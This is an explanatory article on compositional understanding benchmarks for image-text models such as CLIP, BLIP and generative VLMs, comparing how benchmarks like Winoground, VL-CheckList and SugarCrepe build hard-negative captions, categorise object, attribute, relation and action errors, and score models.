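# Compositional understanding benchmarks for image-text models: separating and scoring object, attribute, relation and action errors

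## What a compositional test item contains and how a model answers it

Compositional understanding benchmarks are test sets for AI models that process images and text together. A typical item pairs a picture with one correct description and one that is wrong in a single respect, such as naming the wrong object, giving a colour to the wrong garment or swapping two people's roles. A model that reliably picks the correct description should be using how the parts of the sentence fit together, not just which things it mentions. Whether that inference holds depends on how carefully the test's makers wrote and scored the items. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 such benchmarks in common use, and researchers have released more since.

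### One item in full

*SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of two people. The model receives the photograph with a true description, "a girl in white facing a man in black", and a false one, "a girl in black facing a man in white", and has to pick one.

The two sentences contain the same nine words. Suppose a model represents a sentence by giving each word a vector (a list of numbers) and adding the vectors. Addition ignores order, so both sentences have the same total and get the same score when compared with the photograph, and the model can only guess. Researchers call this a "bag of words" model. It would do better if the false sentence mentioned a horse instead of the man, because it would then only need to detect that the photograph shows no horse.

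Most text encoders do read word order, so an exact tie is rare in practice. The model can also fail on the image side. If its representation of the photograph records a girl, a man, something white and something black, but not which colour goes with which person, it cannot check the pairing the sentence describes, even if it reads the sentence perfectly. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires a model to detect structure in the text, detect structure in the image, and bring the two together.

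Compositional understanding means working out what a description means from its parts and how they fit together. The positive caption is the sentence that correctly describes the image. A hard negative is a caption (or, in some tests, an image) that differs from the correct one in a small, chosen respect and is therefore wrong. Exchanging the colours of two objects in the positive caption creates a hard negative that tests binding, the assignment of an attribute or a role to the right object when several are present. Roles need binding as much as colours do, since "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" also share all their words.

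Ordinary image search tests do not measure compositional understanding. Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, give the example of a picture of a plant inside a yellow vase on top of a black television. If no other caption in the collection mentions both a plant and a television, a model can find the right caption from those two nouns alone. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, reran the searches in two standard retrieval collections after shuffling the words of the captions, and in a second version cut each image into pieces and rearranged those instead. Most of the models lost very little accuracy, so a model can score high on retrieval while barely using word order or layout.

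### COCO, Visual Genome and the scene graph

Most test items use images that people have already described. Ten of the 17 benchmarks surveyed by Udandarao and colleagues draw on the image collections COCO, Visual Genome or both.

COCO (Common Objects in Context) consists of everyday photographs from Flickr. Its makers searched for pairs of object categories so that each picture would contain several objects. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid crowd workers to describe the pictures, and collected five captions from different people for each training and validation image. They asked the workers to write at least eight words, cover all the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. Because workers left out such details, someone in a picture may be wearing a hat even if none of the five captions mentions one. An editor who assumes otherwise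 may produce a false negative, which is a caption that is labelled incorrect but describes the image.

*Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes images in more detail. Crowd workers described an average of 42 regions in each of 108,249 images, and the researchers extracted the objects, attributes and relations from those phrases to build a scene graph for each image. For example, "man jumping over fire hydrant" gives the relation *jumping over*(man, fire hydrant), which is directed from the man to the hydrant, and "yellow fire hydrant" gives the attribute *yellow*. An average image has about 21 objects and 18 relations. The relations include actions, positions and comparisons.

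A scene graph makes editing captions almost mechanical. The graph for the girl and the man would contain two objects, a colour attached to each, and the relation *facing*(girl, man). Replacing one entry gives a hard negative with a new word in it. Swapping the two colour links gives the hard negative above, which has the same entries connected differently.

The photographs in Visual Genome come from COCO, so good results on a COCO-based test and a Visual Genome-based test are not fully independent.

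### Three ways to turn a picture and a caption into a number

A benchmark needs a score *s*(*I*, *c*) from each model for how well caption *c* fits image *I*. The model solves an item if it gives the positive caption the higher score. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang et al., 2024) groups models by how they are trained, but notes that many mix several methods. For testing, it is more useful to group them by the stage at which they combine image and text.

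In a contrastive model they meet only at the very end. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One encoder turns the image into a vector *u*. Another turns the caption into a vector *v* of the same length, without access to the image. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

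*s*(*I*, *c*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*u*| and |*v*| are the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, and training raised the cosine for each true pair and lowered it for every other combination in the batch. Few of those other combinations differ from the true one only in who wears which colour. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that this is why such models do poorly on composition, since recognising the objects is usually enough to match an image with its caption, and training therefore doesn't require the vectors to encode more.

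Joint models let the image and caption interact earlier. In BLIP, developed at Salesforce by Li, Li and colleagues (2022), the layers that process the caption also contain cross-attention, which lets the representation of each word draw on parts of the image. A matching head, a small classifier on top of these layers, labels the pair as matched or unmatched, and the probability of "matched" can serve as the score. Training favored mismatched pairs that BLIP's own contrastive part had rated as similar, so the head was trained on more of the difficult mismatches. BLIP can also run as a purely contrastive model or as a caption writer, so a table that lists only "BLIP" doesn't show which score the testers used. Thrush and colleagues avoided this problem with FLAVA, a similar model, by reporting its matching-head and contrastive scores on separate lines.

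The third kind, the generative model, is a multimodal language model that reads an image and produces text. It has no built-in similarity score, but testers can obtain one by asking a question. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the caption into a fixed template, *Does this figure show "…"? Please answer yes or no*, and read off the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its answer:

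VQAScore(*I*, *c*) = P("Yes" | *I*, question about *c*)

The name comes from visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering questions about pictures. For the item above, the tester queries the model separately with each caption and compares the two probabilities.

On Winoground and EqBen, two demanding benchmarks where each item consists of two images and two captions, Lin and colleagues found that CLIP-based cosine similarity scored around chance level, while VQAScore scored two to five times higher. They also found that the design of the generative model matters. LLaVA-1.5, a popular open model of the time, receives the image before the question and processes its input strictly from left to right, so the question cannot affect how it represents the image. The researchers trained their own model, in which the image and question can influence each other's representations, and it did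 better still.

VQAScore has since become a standard tool. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) used it to score four recent generative models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-12B, alongside contrastive models and BLIP. They changed the wording of the question slightly and took the logarithm of the probability, which doesn't change the captions' ranking. VQAScore requires access to the model's answer probabilities. If a company's interface returns only finished text, the tester has to ask the model to choose between the captions instead, which is a somewhat different task.

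None of these numbers means much by itself. A cosine of 0.3 from CLIP and a probability of 0.8 from a generative model are on different scales, and the benchmark only checks which caption in an item scores higher. A generative model can therefore solve an item even if it would answer "Yes" to both captions. For example, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.97 for the true caption and 0.95 for the false one, which describes a girl in black.

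### One image, one caption, or two of each

Most benchmarks, including ten of the 17 in the survey by Udandarao and colleagues, pair one image with several captions, as in the worked item. This layout is the easiest to build because the maker only has to write a new caption for an existing image.

The reverse layout gives the model one caption and several images. For "a girl in white facing a man in black", the wrong image would show a girl in black facing a man in white, and somebody has to find, stage or generate it. Only two of the 17 benchmarks, SVO-Probes and COLA, use this layout.

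The remaining five use two images and two captions, with each caption true of one image. The model scores all four image-caption pairs, and the tester can check whether each image scores higher with its own caption and each caption scores higher with its own image. With a single image, a tendency to score one caption higher regardless of the image, for example because it sounds more natural, can be mistaken for understanding. This tendency doesn't help with two images, because each caption is right for one and wrong for the other.

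### From FOIL to the tests of 2026

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) introduced FOIL, an early large test of this type, in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*. They used a different layout from those above, taking COCO captions and replacing one noun in each with a related one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". They replaced a noun only if more than one caption writer had used it for that image, so the object was probably prominent, and they never inserted an object that COCO's labels listed as present. From the candidates for each image, they kept the one to which a captioning program gave the highest probability, so that the mistake would not stand out. This gave 297,268 pairs of correct and altered captions.

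The model then saw a single caption and had three tasks: to judge whether it was right, to point to the wrong word, and to supply the correct one. The three systems tested performed close to chance. On a sample of 984 image-caption pairs, the majority of three human annotators gave the right verdict in 92.89% of cases.

Judging a caption alone is harder than choosing between two, because the model needs a threshold for how closely a caption must match the image. FOIL is more lenient in another way, because its wrong captions contain a word that does not fit the image. A bag-of-words model with good object recognition could therefore, in principle, do well. FOIL tests whether a model checks the details of a caption against the image, but it reveals little about binding.

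Later benchmarks focused more on binding and relations. SVO-Probes (2021) tested verbs by offering a choice of photographs for each sentence. Winoground (Thrush et al., 2022) has 400 hand-built groups, each with two captions that use the same words in a different order. ARO (Yuksekgonul et al., 2022) has more than 50,000 items, made by swapping and shuffling words, and CREPE (Ma et al., 2022) varies the length and novelty of its captions. SugarCrepe (Hsieh et al., 2023) showed that models given only the captions could solve most of the existing tests, and used ChatGPT to write more natural wrong captions.

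The tests of 2026 are mostly designed to show why a model fails. *Auto-Comp* (2026) generates every possible reassignment of attributes such as colour among the objects in a caption. Gandhi and colleagues test each part of a caption both alone and inside the full sentence. *CompoSET* (2026) compares images of the same scene that differ by one edit. All 22 contrastive models tested on *CompoSET* scored at or below chance, although they had done well on earlier benchmarks.

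Researchers still use the older test sets to show that a new training method helps, as *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) does with ARO and SugarCrepe. Others use them to choose a model for a job. Gandhi and colleagues list image search with detailed queries, filtering training data from the web, question answering and guiding robots by spoken or written instructions. Developers also often use image-text models to grade the pictures that image generators make. *DEPICT* (2026), a recent grading method, still includes VQAScore with its original question. If the grader gives the same score to a girl in white and a girl in black, a developer cannot use it to tell which image generator follows its instructions.

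## Choosing the error categories: object, attribute, relation and action

A single overall score is enough to rank models, but developers need to know what a model gets wrong to improve it. Most benchmark makers therefore sort their items by error type, which is the kind of content that differs between the right and wrong captions. If the right caption is "a girl in white facing a man in black", changing "a man" to "a horse" creates an object error, and changing "white" to "red" creates an attribute error. Changing "facing" to "behind" creates a relation error, because it changes how two objects are connected. Changing "facing" to "hugging" creates an action error, because it changes what the girl is doing.

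"Facing" is hard to classify as a relation or an action. It describes how two people are positioned in space, but it is a verb, like "hugging". Benchmark makers classify such words differently, so "relation" scores on two benchmarks may measure largely different things.

### VL-CheckList: actions in two places

*VL-CheckList* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides errors into object, attribute and relation. Each item pairs an image with a true text and a copy of that text with one element replaced. The benchmark subdivides attributes into colour, material, size, state (dry or wet hair) and action (a standing or sitting person), and relations into spatial relations and actions. A relation is spatial if the connecting word is a spatial preposition such as "in" or "on". All other relations are actions, which would include "facing".

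An action is therefore classed as an attribute when it involves one person or thing and as a relation when it links two, as in a cat catching or eating a fish. This division is not entirely consistent, since the verbs Zhao and colleagues list as examples of relations include "run", "cry" and "smile", which need no second object.

Some models score very differently on the two kinds of action. ViLT, an early joint model, chose the right text for 80.0% of the attribute actions but only 64.6% of the relation actions, and LXMERT, another joint model, dropped from 76.4% to 61.5%. CLIP scored about 74% on both. A pooled "action" score would have hidden the gaps of about 15 points for ViLT and LXMERT, though some of the difference may come from the pictures, because the two categories draw on partly different image collections.

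Pooling also hides large differences within the relation category. CLIP's overall relation score was 64.2%, but of the seven models it scored highest on relation actions (74.1%) and lowest on spatial relations (49.1%, where guessing gives 50%). High relation scores on this benchmark should also be interpreted cautiously, because Udandarao and colleagues reached 88.1% on the relation items with a model that was given only the texts.

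### Winoground: tags for the words that move

Thrush and colleagues tagged each of Winoground's 400 caption pairs according to which words change places. They used the tag Object for the 141 pairs that swap noun phrases and Relation for the 233 that swap verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs. The remaining 26 pairs combine both kinds of swap or change a word's part of speech, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present".

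The Relation tag is much broader here than in VL-CheckList. It covers swapping the adjectives in "the taller person hugs the shorter person", which most other benchmark makers would call an attribute error. The reasoning, which comes from linguistics, is that "taller" and "hugs" are both relational because each needs a noun to apply to.

The object categories in Winoground and VL-CheckList differ even more. Winoground's Object tag covers pairs such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". Both pictures contain a lightbulb and plants, so the model has to work out which surrounds which. A VL-CheckList object item replaces the correct noun phrase with a random one, so the model only has to notice that the named object is missing from the picture. The same label therefore covers both recognising an object and working out its role, two abilities that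 compositional tests are supposed to separate.

### MMComposition: a longer list for generative models

Generative models can answer questions as well as choose captions, which allows a wider range of tests. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MMCOMPOSITION*, argued that object, attribute and relation scores give only a rough picture and leave out counting, interactions between objects and more complex combinations. Their benchmark has 4,342 questions in 13 categories:

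- Perception has seven: attributes, objects, counting, relations, spotting differences, text rendering and visual similarity.
- Reasoning has five: attributes, objects, counting, relations and object interaction.
- Probing is a category of its own, in which the model has to pick out every true statement from a list.

GPT-4o sorted the questions into categories, and people then checked its choices.

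The finer division reveals a gap between counting perception and counting reasoning. InternVL2-40B, the best of the 54 models tested in 2024, scored 45% on perception and 85% on reasoning. Random guessing gives 22% and 39%, so the number of answer options explains only part of the gap.

However, several of the categories name a task rather than a kind of content. Spotting differences requires comparing two images, so a model may fail because it handles pairs of images badly, whatever the difference is. Probing has an unusual answer format. Hua and colleagues attribute the difficulty of these categories partly to multiple images and to questions with no fixed number of correct answers. They also took much of their raw material from older benchmarks, including VL-CheckList, ARO, SugarCrepe and Winoground, so some of their categories relabel content that other researchers had already sorted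 differently.

### The same labels side by side

SugarCrepe's seven item types combine a form of edit (replacing, swapping or adding) with object, attribute or relation. VisMin (2024) and MinCU (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) use pairs of pictures that differ in one small respect, and both have the categories object, attribute, counting and relation. In MinCU, "relation" means that an object changes position between the two pictures. Moving a cup from the left end of a table to the right is a relation change, although "a cup on a table" is true of both pictures.

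The table shows which label each benchmark gives to an error of each kind.

| Benchmark | Object | Attribute | Spatial relation | Action | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-CheckList | Object | Attribute | Relation (spatial) | Attribute (action) for one participant, Relation (action) for two | No label |
| Winoground | Object, if noun phrases trade places | Relation | Relation | Relation | Relation |
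| SugarCrepe | Object | Attribute | Relation | Relation | No label |
| VisMin | Object | Attribute | Relation | No label | Counting |
| MMComposition | Object perception or reasoning | Attribute perception or reasoning | Relation perception or reasoning | No label; object interaction is closest | Counting perception or reasoning |
| MinCU | Object | Attribute, including state | Relation (object moved) | No label | Counting |

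All six benchmarks classify spatial errors as some form of "relation" error. All except Winoground also categorize object and attribute errors the same way, but the benchmarks differ in how they categorize action and counting errors.

### Four boundary cases

Whether the caption "a sitting dog" is true depends only on the dog's posture, which benchmarks classify differently. VL-CheckList treats posture as an attribute, under the subtype "action". MinCU has no action category, so posture fits best in its attribute category, which includes changes of state. Winoground tags "a person stands and a dog sits" and its reversal as Relation because the swapped words are verbs.

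When a second object is involved, the category can depend on how the annotator worded the relation, even for the same picture. For a picture of a dog sitting on a sofa, VL-CheckList's rule classifies the relation as spatial if the scene graph contains *on*(dog, sofa). If the annotator wrote *sitting on*(dog, sofa), the rule classifies it as an action because the connecting phrase is no longer a plain preposition.

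Zhao and colleagues give open and closed doors as an example of actions that are impossible to judge without a sequence of frames. A photograph of a half-open door can't show whether somebody is opening or closing it, but the gap that makes the door open is usually visible. As a state, "open" belongs with dry and wet hair among VL-CheckList's attributes, and MinCU also counts states as attributes. Under Winoground's grammatical rule, however, exchanging "open" and "closed" between two doors is a Relation swap. A benchmark designer can avoid confusing the state with the action by writing "the door is open" and "the door is shut", and leaving out doors that are only ajar.

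The visual evidence for the caption "a man holding a cup" is the hand, the cup and the contact between them. VL-CheckList classifies holding as a relation of the subtype action, and SugarCrepe classifies it simply as a relation. In MMComposition it seems to fit both relation perception and object interaction. In MinCU, the only way to create a contrast would be to move the cup out of the man's hand, which would again be a relation. In Winoground the label depends on the edit, and swapping "a person" and "books" in "a person holding up books" is tagged Object.

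The choice of wrong caption matters at least as much as the error category assigned to it. If a photograph shows a man holding a cup, a model has to detect the contact to reject "a man standing beside a cup", and the absence of water or a sponge to reject "a man washing a cup". "A man picking up a cup" is unusable because it may well be true of the same photograph.

The number in "three cups" describes the group rather than any single cup, so the model has to find every cup in the picture, including partly hidden ones, and count each one once. VisMin, MinCU and MMComposition have a category for counting, while VL-CheckList and SugarCrepe do not. Winoground puts counting under Relation, as in the pair that swaps the numbers in "there are three people and two windows".

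The caption "two cups" is arguably true of a picture with three cups, so a strict reader could call it a false negative when it is used as the wrong caption. "Exactly two cups" avoids this problem. In edited pictures, counting changes can also closely resemble object changes. In MinCU's terms, adding a cup to an empty table introduces an object, and adding another cup changes a count.

### What happened when researchers regrouped 33 tasks

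Anyone combining results from several benchmarks must decide how to handle these labels. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) had to make this decision in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, when they tested whether image generators can also recognise the right caption. Their method adds noise to a picture, has the generator predict that noise once with each caption, and picks the caption that gives the smallest prediction error. They tested three versions of the generator Stable Diffusion and five CLIP models on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks.

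Jeong and colleagues regrouped the benchmarks' tasks into their own categories. The four main ones are object, attribute, position and counting, with smaller ones for complex relations, actions, size and written text. They put VisMin's relation task under position, and the relation tasks of ARO, SugarCrepe and Winoground under complex relations, along with ARO's tests of shuffled word order. They moved COLA's "multi-object" task to attributes because it depends on the objects' attributes. They counted a task about the state of things as a complex relation, although VL-CheckList and MinCU treat states as attributes.

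The scores show why VisMin's relation task needed a different group from SugarCrepe's:

| Task, under its original label | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Stable Diffusion 3 medium | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisMin, relation | 9% | 44% | 25% |
| Winoground, relation | 27% | 33% | 25% |
| ARO, relation | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| SugarCrepe, relation | 72% | 58% | 50% |

The image generator scores far above OpenCLIP, an openly released version of CLIP, on VisMin but well below it on SugarCrepe. Someone who looked up "relation" in only one of these benchmarks could therefore conclude that either model is better, depending on the benchmark. The guessing levels differ because a VisMin or Winoground item counts as solved only if the model picks the right caption for both pictures, but that difference alone would not reverse the order of two models.

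The new groups also mix different kinds of tasks. The object group contains VisMin's object task, in which another object replaces the right one, and Winoground's object swaps, in which two objects trade roles. Under the same scoring rule, OpenCLIP solved 91% of the first and 40% of the second, so an average would mostly reflect how many tasks of each kind the group contains.

Udandarao and colleagues surveyed many of the same benchmarks as Jeong and colleagues in the same year, but used different categories: attribute, relation, object and word order. They listed the video-based part of EqBen under attribute, relation and object, whereas it makes up Jeong and colleagues' whole action group. Even when two benchmarks use the same category name, their scores are comparable only if their items match in what changes between the right and the wrong caption, in the form of the edit and in the scoring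 rule.

### Decisions for a designer

A short list of categories leaves more items for each and makes the benchmark easier to explain, but a long list can locate a weakness, as VL-CheckList's spatial subtype did for CLIP. Designers can get much of both benefits by giving each item several tags and deciding later which to pool. Thrush and colleagues partly did this by recording whether a caption has one main predicate or two, as well as the type of swap. CLIP picked the right captions for both images in 35% of the groups with one predicate and 19% of those with two, so a category with more complicated sentences can look harder for reasons unrelated to its error type. Object size is also worth tagging, since CLIP scored 89% on VL-CheckList's object items when the object was large and 76% when it was small.

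Actions and spatial relations should have separate labels, given CLIP's 25-point gap on VL-CheckList and the image generator's advantage on VisMin's relation task. It also seems worth separating one-participant actions from two-participant actions, because only the latter require the model to work out who is acting on whom.

It is less clear whether counting belongs among these categories. "Three cups" involves little composition, and a model may fail it because it loses track of small objects. "Three cups and two plates", with "two cups and three plates" as the hard negative, does test binding, since the model has to attach each number to the right objects. Including plain counting can change an overall score considerably. On MinCU, where a model must describe a change and mark its location, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59 out of 100 for object changes and 26 for counting changes, while GPT-5.4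 scored about 20 for both. Reporting counting separately and leaving it out of the average avoids this problem.

A caption can negate an object ("no cup"), an attribute ("not red") or an action ("not holding"), so negation works better as an additional tag than as a separate category. The survey by Udandarao and colleagues lists CC-Neg, a set of 228,246 items built around negated captions, under attributes, relations and objects, so a reader looking for tests of negation would not find it by its labels.

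The number of items limits how many categories a benchmark can support. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error is widest at *p* = 0.5, where 20 items give a margin of 22 percentage points, 100 items give 10, and 500 items, the size of each MinCU category, give a little over 4. A margin of 5 points takes about 385 items. Thirteen categories of that size would need some 5,000 questions, more than MMComposition has. Its categories also vary widely in size. Every score it reports for text rendering is a multiple of 1/56, which suggests that the category has only 56 questions and a margin of up to 13 points. By the same reasoning, the three EqBen tasks that make up Jeong and colleagues' action group appear to have 20 items each.

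These figures hold only if the items are independent. Ten captions for one photograph provide less information than ten captions for ten photographs, because a model that misreads the photograph may get all ten wrong. But testers who compare two models on the same items can usually detect smaller gaps than the margins suggest, because items that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores.

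## Writing captions that are wrong in one respect

After choosing an error type, benchmark makers still have to decide how to change the sentence. They can replace a word, swap two, add something, shuffle the order or negate. The edit form determines what a model has to notice to reject the caption. For the photograph of a girl in white facing a man in black, the five forms give captions like these:

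| Edit form | Wrong caption | What is enough to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | a girl in white facing a horse in black | Noticing that there is no horse |
| Swap | a girl in black facing a man in white | Knowing who wears which colour |
| Add | a girl in white facing a man in black and a dog | Noticing that there is no dog |
| Shuffle | white a in girl man facing black a in | Noticing that this is not a sentence |
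| Negate | a girl in white not facing a man in black | Understanding "not", or avoiding any caption that contains it |

### What each edit tests

A bag-of-words model can reject most captions with a replaced object, as it can with FOIL's wrong nouns. A replaced relation is harder to detect. "A girl in white behind a man in black" mentions only people and colours that are in the photograph, so the model has to check where the two people are relative to each other.

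Makers can also take the replacement object from the same picture, so that a model can't reject the caption just by detecting that an object is absent. *HNC* (Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues, 2023) does this with scene graphs. If a picture shows a cup on a table and a lamp on a shelf, "a lamp on the table" names only things that are present, so the model has to identify where the lamp is. *HNC* also uses lookup tables of suitable words so that a program does not replace the apple in "the girl is eating an apple" with a table.

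A swapped caption keeps every word, so rejecting it requires binding, but a swap doesn't always make the caption false. If the girl faces the man, the man usually faces the girl too, so exchanging them in the running example gives another true sentence. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore removed symmetric relations such as "near" and "next to" from ARO. They also required the two objects to belong to different categories, since swapping two dogs changes nothing.

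Benchmarks can give the same kind of swap different names. ARO's relation items swap the two objects around a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". SugarCrepe classifies this edit as an object swap. Both test whether the model matches each object to its role.

Adding an object to a caption gives the model another chance to notice that something is missing from the image. It also makes the wrong caption longer than the right one, so a model that favours longer texts will score too low and one that favours shorter texts will score too high. Ma and colleagues included a related edit in CREPE, in which "a pink car" becomes "a blue car and a pink toy". Models rejected these captions more easily than those with a single replacement, and the researchers suspect that the extra wrong content gives a model more chances to detect an error.

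ARO includes a test that shuffles a caption's words instead of making the caption wrong in one respect. The model must choose between a COCO or Flickr caption and four reordered versions, which a program makes by moving only the nouns and adjectives, moving only the other words, rearranging blocks of three words, or scrambling the words inside each block. Random guessing scores 20%, and in 2022 BLIP scored not far above that. But most of the reordered captions are ungrammatical and make no clear claim about the picture. A model may therefore pick the original only because it is well-formed English, and a wrong choice can't be attributed to objects, attributes or relations.

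Negation has a simpler flaw. If "no" and "not" occur only in the wrong captions, a model can identify those captions by looking for these words. Hsieh and colleagues left both shuffling and negation out of SugarCrepe for these reasons. Negation can still work if it also appears in true captions. Dönmez and colleagues have a template that swaps "there is no" and "there is at least one", and either version can be true.

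### From scene graphs to language models

ARO's captions come entirely from rules. Yuksekgonul and colleagues started from scene graphs for Visual Genome images and discarded every object that took up less than a quarter of the image's width or height. For each remaining pair with a suitable relation, they cut out the smallest rectangle containing both objects and filled the template "the [object 1] is [relation] [object 2]". They then swapped the objects to make the wrong caption. For the attribute items, they used two objects with one attribute each, as in "the crouched cat and the open door", and swapped the attributes.

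This produced 23,937 relation items and 28,748 attribute items with little effort, but the scene graphs determined how often each relation and attribute appeared. "To the left of" and "to the right of" account for 15,482 of the relation items, or 65%, while "eating" has only 21. CLIP scored 49% on each of those two spatial relations, but averaged 59% across all 48 relations when they were weighted equally. Whether CLIP appears to be guessing therefore depends on how the relations are weighted.

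CREPE also uses rules to vary the length of its captions. Ma and colleagues took random walks through a scene graph to collect 4 to 12 objects, attributes and relations. A template turned the smallest sets into captions, and GPT-3 wrote the longer ones. Programs then replaced, swapped or negated parts of each caption. Model accuracy fell towards chance on replacements as the captions grew longer, and fell below chance on swaps. Some of this may be noise, since people judged only about 84% of the sampled wrong captions in this part of CREPE to be false.

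Rules also produce odd sentences. Hsieh and colleagues ran CREPE's code on COCO captions and compared the results with ChatGPT's. Given a caption about a woman standing behind a fence and looking at an elephant, the code produced "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant." ChatGPT swapped the woman and the elephant, which describes a strange but possible scene. Human judges found ChatGPT's swaps more sensible in 68% of cases and equally sensible in 28%.

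To make SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues gave ChatGPT instructions and at least seven worked examples for each kind of edit. They split a replacement into three requests:

1. Find the objects, attributes or relations in the caption.
2. Pick one at random and suggest something to put in its place. Here they raised the setting that controls randomness, to get varied suggestions.
3. Write the new sentence, which has to be fluent and make sense.

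For a swap, ChatGPT first checked whether the caption contained two parts that could sensibly change places. People then removed supposedly wrong captions that were true of the picture, and a final filter balanced how natural the right and wrong captions sounded.

The result has 7,512 items in seven types. Relations are only replaced, because swapping two relations generally gives nonsense and adding one often gives an implausible sentence.

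Because a language model writes freely, it may change more than one thing in a caption. From "Two adult bears play fight in the water", CREPE's code produced bears fighting "in the soda", which is implausible but changes only one word. ChatGPT wrote "A flock of ducks play fight in the water", which changes both the animal and the number of animals. An image-text model that rejects this caption may be responding to either change.

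### Counting every wrong colour caption

*Auto-Comp* avoids unplanned changes by starting from a list of facts instead of an existing caption. The pipeline draws objects from a vocabulary of 250 and colours from a vocabulary of 20, then fills a template to produce captions such as "a red cube and a blue sphere on a white background". An image generator makes the matching picture, and other models check it. A language model also writes a second version of each caption that puts the same objects in a realistic scene. The set has 175,221 captioned images.

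Because the program knows every fact in the caption, it can list all the ways to get them wrong. With *N* objects and *N* colours, there are *N*! ways to assign the colours, so the swap test has *N*! − 1 wrong captions. That is one for two objects and five for three. A harder test, the Confusion Benchmark, also allows repeats. Each of the *N* object positions can hold any of the *N* objects, which gives *N*^*N* arrangements, and the same is true of the colours. Multiplying the two and subtracting the original caption gives

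*N*^*N* × *N*^*N* − 1 = *N*^(2*N*) − 1

Two objects give 4 × 4 − 1 = 15 wrong captions, and three give 27 × 27 − 1 = 728. The table sorts the 15 captions for a red cube and a blue sphere and shows how often contrastive models' wrong answers fell into each group.

| What changes | Example | Captions | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours swapped | a blue cube and a red sphere | 2 | 47% |
| One colour used twice | a red cube and a red sphere | 4 | 15% |
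| One object used twice | a red cube and a blue cube | 4 | 29% |
| One object and one colour used twice | a red cube and a red cube | 4 | 10% |
| Only the order of mention | a blue sphere and a red cube | 1 | Not listed |

The last caption is still true. The formula counts one such reordering for two objects and five for three, so the numbers of false captions are actually 14 and 723, respectively. It is unclear whether the reordered captions were among the answer choices. The stated guessing level of 6.3% is one in 16, which would include them. But people scored 97.5% on the simple pictures, which would be very unlikely if two of the choices were correct.

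The scores below are for colours on a white background.

| | Two objects, swap | Two objects, confusion | Three objects, swap | Three objects, confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 6.3% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenCLIP) | 55.2% | 34.3% | 15.5% | 3.0% |
| SigLIP 2 Giant | 74.0% | 54.3% | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| InternVL3-14B | 90.3% | 74.8% | 82.5% | 39.8% |
| People | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

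SigLIP 2, a contrastive model that Google released in 2025, clearly beats the older CLIP model on two-object swaps, but both score close to chance on three-object swaps. InternVL3, an open generative model from the same year, solves most of the three-object swaps, so matching three colours to the right objects is much harder for contrastive models than for generative ones.

*Auto-Comp* interprets the lower confusion scores as a separate weakness for captions with repeated words, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Swapped colours make up only 2 of the 15 captions but account for almost half of the errors, so a model is far more likely to choose a given swap than a given caption with a repeat. Adding more options can also lower scores. A model with a 99.9% chance of rejecting each wrong caption, independently of the others, would reject all 728 only 48% of the time. People chose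 from at most 50 captions, so their 96% is not directly comparable with InternVL3's 39.8%.

SigLIP 2 Giant's score on the two-object colour confusion test fell from 52.3% to 41.8% when the same objects were shown in realistic scenes instead of on plain backgrounds. Its score on position swaps, such as a table on a chair instead of a chair on a table, rose from 61.4% to 75.2%. Realistic scenes add other colours that can cause errors, but they may also contain clues about where things are.

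### SugarCrepe's scores by type

SugarCrepe lets researchers compare edit forms on a single image collection. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 CLIP models on it in 2023. The table gives one commonly used model's scores and the highest score any of the 17 reached on each type. Guessing gives 50% on every type.

| Type | Items | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Best of 17 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 1,652 | 90.9% | 96.9% | 100% |
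| Replace attribute | 788 | 80.1% | 88.1% | 99% |
| Replace relation | 1,406 | 69.2% | 74.8% | 97% |
| Swap objects | 246 | 61.4% | 67.5% | 99% |
| Swap attributes | 666 | 64.0% | 74.9% | 100% |
| Add object | 2,062 | 77.2% | 93.1% | 99% |
| Add attribute | 692 | 68.8% | 86.1% | 99% |

CLIP scored highest when the wrong caption named an object missing from the image and lowest when both captions contained the same things. Larger models and more training data helped most with added objects and attributes, where the best scores are 16 and 17 points higher than those of ViT-B/32. The gain for swapped objects is 6 points, which is about the margin of error for 246 items.

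An overall score hides much of this because swaps make up only 12% of the items. ViT-B/32 scores about 77% when averaged over items and 73% when averaged over types.

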